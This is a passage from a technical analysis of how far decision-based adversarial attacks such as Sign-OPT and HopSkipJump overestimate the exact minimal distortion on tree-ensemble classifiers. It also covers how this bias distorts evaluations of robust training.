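On the ten digits, HopSkipJump stopped at 8 times the exact minimum distance and Sign-OPT at 14 times. The largest change to any pixel averages about 4 grey levels for the nearest adversarial example, compared with about 30 for HopSkipJump and 50 for Sign-OPT.

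Both attacks came much closer to r* on ijcnn, where they ended 39% above it, and on breast cancer, where they ended about 16% above it and did much better than Cube. So a decision-based attack can give a usable estimate of r* on some tree ensembles. The relative gap was widest on web spam, where Sign-OPT's distance was about 16 times r* and HopSkipJump's about 29 times, although both distances look tiny in absolute terms.

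These figures are probably not the best an attack can achieve using only labels. On the GBDT for 2 and 6, Sign-OPT's average of 0.480 is nearly three times the 0.168 that Chen and colleagues got from the older OPT. Both papers cite the same public collection of models, and their averages for the exact minimum distance, 0.065 and 0.064, almost agree. Sign-OPT normally needs fewer queries than OPT, so this result is odd. OPT's smoothed version of the ℓ∞ distance may have helped, or OPT may have run for longer. Neither paper gives the total number of queries used for these averages, so it's hard to tell.

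### The gap in other norms

Zhang and colleagues also measured ℓ2 and ℓ1 distortion, and the table gives the results for the ten digits. They didn't run HopSkipJump in ℓ1, and Cube's ℓ2 and ℓ1 distances come from adversarial examples that it optimised for ℓ∞.

| Norm | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact r* | Sign-OPT ÷ r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 14 |
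| ℓ2 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 0.310 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 28 |
| ℓ1 | 22.8 | – | 2.16 | 0.341 | 0.207 | 110 |

Sign-OPT's gap widens from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 because the attack seems to change many more pixels than it needs to. If an attack changes k pixels by the same amount and leaves the rest alone, its ℓ1 distance is √k times its ℓ2 distance. The average exact distances fit a change to about 23 pixels, and Sign-OPT's average distances fit a change to about 360. These counts are rough because each norm had its own runs and the ℓ1 averages cover only 50 images.

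Sign-OPT's random directions change all 784 pixels at once. A pixel that has no effect on the label still adds to the ℓ1 distance until the attack restores its original value, whereas it adds nothing to the ℓ∞ distance as long as another pixel has changed more. On ijcnn, which has only 22 features, there are far fewer values to restore, and Sign-OPT's distance was 19% above the optimum in ℓ2 and 25% above it in ℓ1.

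### Running time as a stand-in for queries

The benchmark reports running time because queries are hard to count for white-box attacks. All attacks ran with 20 threads. On the ten-digit model under ℓ∞, the average times per image were:

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 3.70 |
| HopSkipJump | 28.7 in the results table, 1.8 in the text |
| Cube | 4.42 |
| LT-Attack | 0.237 |
| Exact solver | 375 |

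According to a note in the paper, HopSkipJump's running time fluctuates. The lower figure is probably more typical, because the attack took 1.81 seconds on the clothing model, which has the same number of trees and features, and 1.68 seconds on a robust digit model.

Running time depends partly on the number of model evaluations. On the clothing images, Sign-OPT spent 72.8% of its time inside the XGBoost library and HopSkipJump spent 57.3%. But two attacks with equal query counts may take different amounts of time. An attack with local access to the model can send hundreds of queries in one batch, which XGBoost processes in parallel. Bisection can't batch its queries because each one depends on the previous answer.

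For an outsider, the number of queries usually limits the speed of an attack. If a remote service takes 0.1 seconds per query and accepts only one at a time, HopSkipJump's 17,000 queries take nearly half an hour, compared with two seconds on a local copy. LT-Attack takes a quarter of a second, but an outsider can't use it because it requires the model file.

An owner who has the model file may not need a decision-based attack. On the 1,000-tree model for the digits 2 and 6, the exact solver found the minimal ℓ2 distortion in 2.52 seconds on average. Sign-OPT took 7.29 seconds and found a distortion 12 times as large. But the solver's running time is much less predictable. On HIGGS under ℓ∞, it took 52 minutes per example, compared with 0.465 seconds for Sign-OPT and 0.036 seconds for LT-Attack.

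### Features, trees and the kind of ensemble

The large gaps occur on data with many features, so dimension is the obvious suspect. Some loss of accuracy would occur on a smooth model too. Xu and colleagues derive how well an average of signed random directions matches the true gradient. For q perpendicular directions in d features, the expected squared cosine of the angle between the two is

( 1 + (2/π)(q − 1) ) / d.

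A cosine of 1 means that the estimate points in the same direction as the gradient, and 0 means that it is perpendicular. With 200 directions, the typical cosine is about 0.71 for 254 features and 0.40 for 784. With 22 features, 22 directions are enough to reach 0.81. An attack on images therefore needs more queries per iteration to estimate the gradient's direction equally well, whatever the model.

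But dimension alone can't explain why Sign-OPT's ℓ2 distance on the digit GBDT is 28 times r*. Cheng and colleagues attacked a neural network with the same 784 input pixels, and OPT's distance was 20% above that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack after about 23,000 queries and 2% above it after 126,000. The white-box distance is itself an upper bound on the minimum, so OPT's true gap may be larger, but the measured gap is far below a factor of 28.

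The number of trees also seems to matter. Chen and colleagues' GBDTs for diabetes and cod-rna both have eight features, but OPT's overestimate was 28% for the diabetes model, which has 20 trees, and 56% for the cod-rna model, which has 80. For a single tree trained on the diabetes data, it was only 8%. More trees cut the space into smaller cells and give the boundary more corners, which would make it harder to walk along.

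Tree count alone doesn't explain the benchmark results. The HIGGS model has 300 trees and 28 features, and Sign-OPT's final distance was a little over twice r*. The web-spam model has only 100 trees but 254 features, and the ratio was about 16. The ten-digit model has 400 trees and the model for 2 and 6 has 1,000, yet Sign-OPT's ratio falls from 14 on the first to 7 on the second. These two models also differ in tree depth, which drops from 8 to 4, and in number of classes, which drops from ten to two.

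The cleanest comparison in Chen and colleagues' tests is between the two ordinary ensembles for the digits 2 and 6, which both have 784 features and 1,000 trees with a depth of 4. OPT's distance was 2.63 times r* on the GBDT and 1.49 times r* on the random forest, so the way the trees work together must matter too. In a GBDT, later trees correct the errors of earlier ones, which may leave small adversarial cells that a walk easily misses. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the forest was also less accurate, at 98.3% compared with 99.8%.

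Zhang and colleagues' results for random forests cover only Cube, LT-Attack and the exact solver, which limits their use as a check. LT-Attack matched the exact ℓ2 average, to the reported precision, on six of the nine forests. On the ten-digit forest both averages were 0.018, whereas LT-Attack's average on the corresponding GBDT was 67% above r*. Forests may therefore be easier to search in general, though LT-Attack's success is little evidence of how well an attacker who can't see the leaves would do.

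### Robust training narrows the relative gap

Chen and colleagues change how a tree chooses its splits. For each candidate threshold, they find the training examples within a distance ε of it (0.3 for the digits), which an attacker could push to either side. In boosted trees, they compute the quality of the split four times: with these examples left where they are, with all of them on the left, with all of them on the right, and with each moved to the opposite side. The lowest of the four becomes the threshold's score, and the tree uses the threshold with the highest score. This favours thresholds with few training examples nearby.

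Zhang and colleagues repeated their benchmark on robustly trained models. The table shows each attack's average ℓ∞ distortion divided by the exact average, before and after robust training.

| Data | Sign-OPT, ordinary | Sign-OPT, robust | HopSkipJump, ordinary | HopSkipJump, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all ten | 13.9 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Clothing images | 11.9 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
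| Web spam | 16 | 3.1 | 29 | 2.9 |
| Forest cover | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| ijcnn | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On the robust ten-digit model, Sign-OPT reached 0.513 and HopSkipJump 0.389, against an exact average r* of 0.270. Both attacks ended slightly farther above r* than on the ordinary model. The excess rose from 0.103 to 0.119 for HopSkipJump and from 0.181 to 0.243 for Sign-OPT. Their ratios to r* fell because r* itself grew from 0.014 to 0.270. On the model for 2 and 6, by contrast, the absolute excess of both attacks was smaller after robust training.

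A simpler boundary could still account for part of the improvement in the ratios. Chen and colleagues plotted the boundaries of single trees on data with two features, and robust training visibly reduced the number of steps. It is harder to see whether the same happens in an ensemble of hundreds of trees with 784 features.

The two halves of the benchmark also use different test examples, so comparing averages between them can mislead. In a separate comparison on 500 test examples for each model, robust training raises the average for ijcnn from 0.031 to 0.036. In the benchmark, the exact average falls from 0.031 to 0.022, which would suggest that the defence made the model less robust. In the robust half, the attacks' averages cover up to 5,000 examples while the solver's cover at most 1,000, so the ratios in the table are approximate.

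### Whole numbers, categories and newer attacks

All of these measurements treat features as continuous, but many columns in real tables can't take every value between their extremes. Suppose the first feature of the two-stump model, which has a threshold of 4, must be a whole number. The input (4.001, 0) is no longer allowed, so the nearest adversarial example is (5, 0) and the minimal distortion rises from 4 to 5.

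Rounding can also remove the information that a boundary-walking attack depends on. HopSkipJump's probes can change a typical pixel by far less than one grey level. If the service rounds pixels to whole grey levels before classifying the image, nearly all of these probes may become the same image and return the same label. The attacker would then have to use probes that change the pixels much more.

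Categories are harder still. When a table stores a category, such as soil type, in yes-or-no columns, changing the type alters two columns by 1 each, a distortion of 1 in ℓ∞, 1.41 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1. Random noise on every column almost never gives a valid record. The forest-cover data contain such columns, yet the exact average r* in the benchmark was 0.028, so very few of the nearest adversarial examples can involve a complete change of category. A benchmark restricted to valid records might give larger distances and a different ranking of the attacks.

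The newer decision-based attacks by Xu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues don't settle the matter, because both groups targeted image models. The recent tabular tests by Djilani and colleagues and by Alevcan and colleagues include tree ensembles, but they measure how often an attack succeeds within a limit and don't measure the distance from r*.

### Overestimated distances and the comparison of defences

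Researchers often judge a defence by how much it increases the distortion that an attack needs. If the attack overestimates r* by the same factor on both models, the factor cancels out and the comparison is still correct. Otherwise,

measured improvement = true improvement × (overestimate on the defended model ÷ overestimate on the original model).

On Chen and colleagues' GBDT for 2 and 6, OPT overestimated r* by a factor of 2.63 for the ordinary model and 1.29 for the robust one. The defence's improvement measured with OPT was therefore 2.42 times, about half the 4.92 times given by the exact solver. OPT understated the improvement in all eight ensemble comparisons where they had exact values, though usually by much less. On ijcnn, for example, it gave 1.15 times instead of 1.19.

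For the ten digits, the apparent benefit of robust training varies almost eightfold with the method of measurement:

| Method | Ordinary model | Robust model | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| OPT | 0.072 | 0.373 | 5.2 times |
| LT-Attack | 0.029 | 0.298 | 10 times |
| Exact solver | 0.014 | 0.278 | 20 times |

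The OPT figures come from Chen and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues. There are some differences in test images, so the exact factors are uncertain, but it is clear enough that the defence seemed to help less when the attack was weaker.

Attack error can also make two equally robust models look different. Suppose both have an r* of 0.02. If an attack stops at 0.03 on the first and at 0.09 on the second because the second has more local minima, the second will look three times as robust. A training method that added local minima without increasing r* would then be mistaken for a defence.

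Attack distances can also make comparisons between models inaccurate. For 2 and 6, OPT gave an average of 0.168 on the ordinary GBDT and 0.180 on the ordinary forest, a difference of 7%. The exact averages are 0.064 and 0.121, so the forest's minimal distortion is nearly twice the GBDT's. In the benchmark, HopSkipJump's distance was larger for the 2-or-6 GBDT (0.277) than for the breast-cancer model (0.256), although the breast-cancer model's exact r* is more than three times as large.

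Claims about how an ensemble's size affects its robustness need the same caution. Chen and colleagues found that OPT's average distortion on digits rose from 0.033 with 20 trees per class to 0.072 with 200, and concluded that models with more trees were generally more robust on this data set. On forest-cover records, the average fell from 0.066 to 0.055 as the number of trees grew. They had no exact minimum distortions for either data set. Since OPT's overestimate tends to grow with the number of trees in their other GBDTs, some of the increase on digits may come from a harder search rather than greater robustness.

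A loose upper bound from an attack can still support a firm conclusion when it is compared with a lower bound. Verification guarantees that the robust digit model's average r* is at least 0.255, and HopSkipJump shows that the ordinary model's average is at most 0.117. The defence therefore raised the average by a factor of at least 2.2, however far HopSkipJump stopped from the nearest adversarial example. With LT-Attack's upper bound of 0.029, the factor is at least 8.8.
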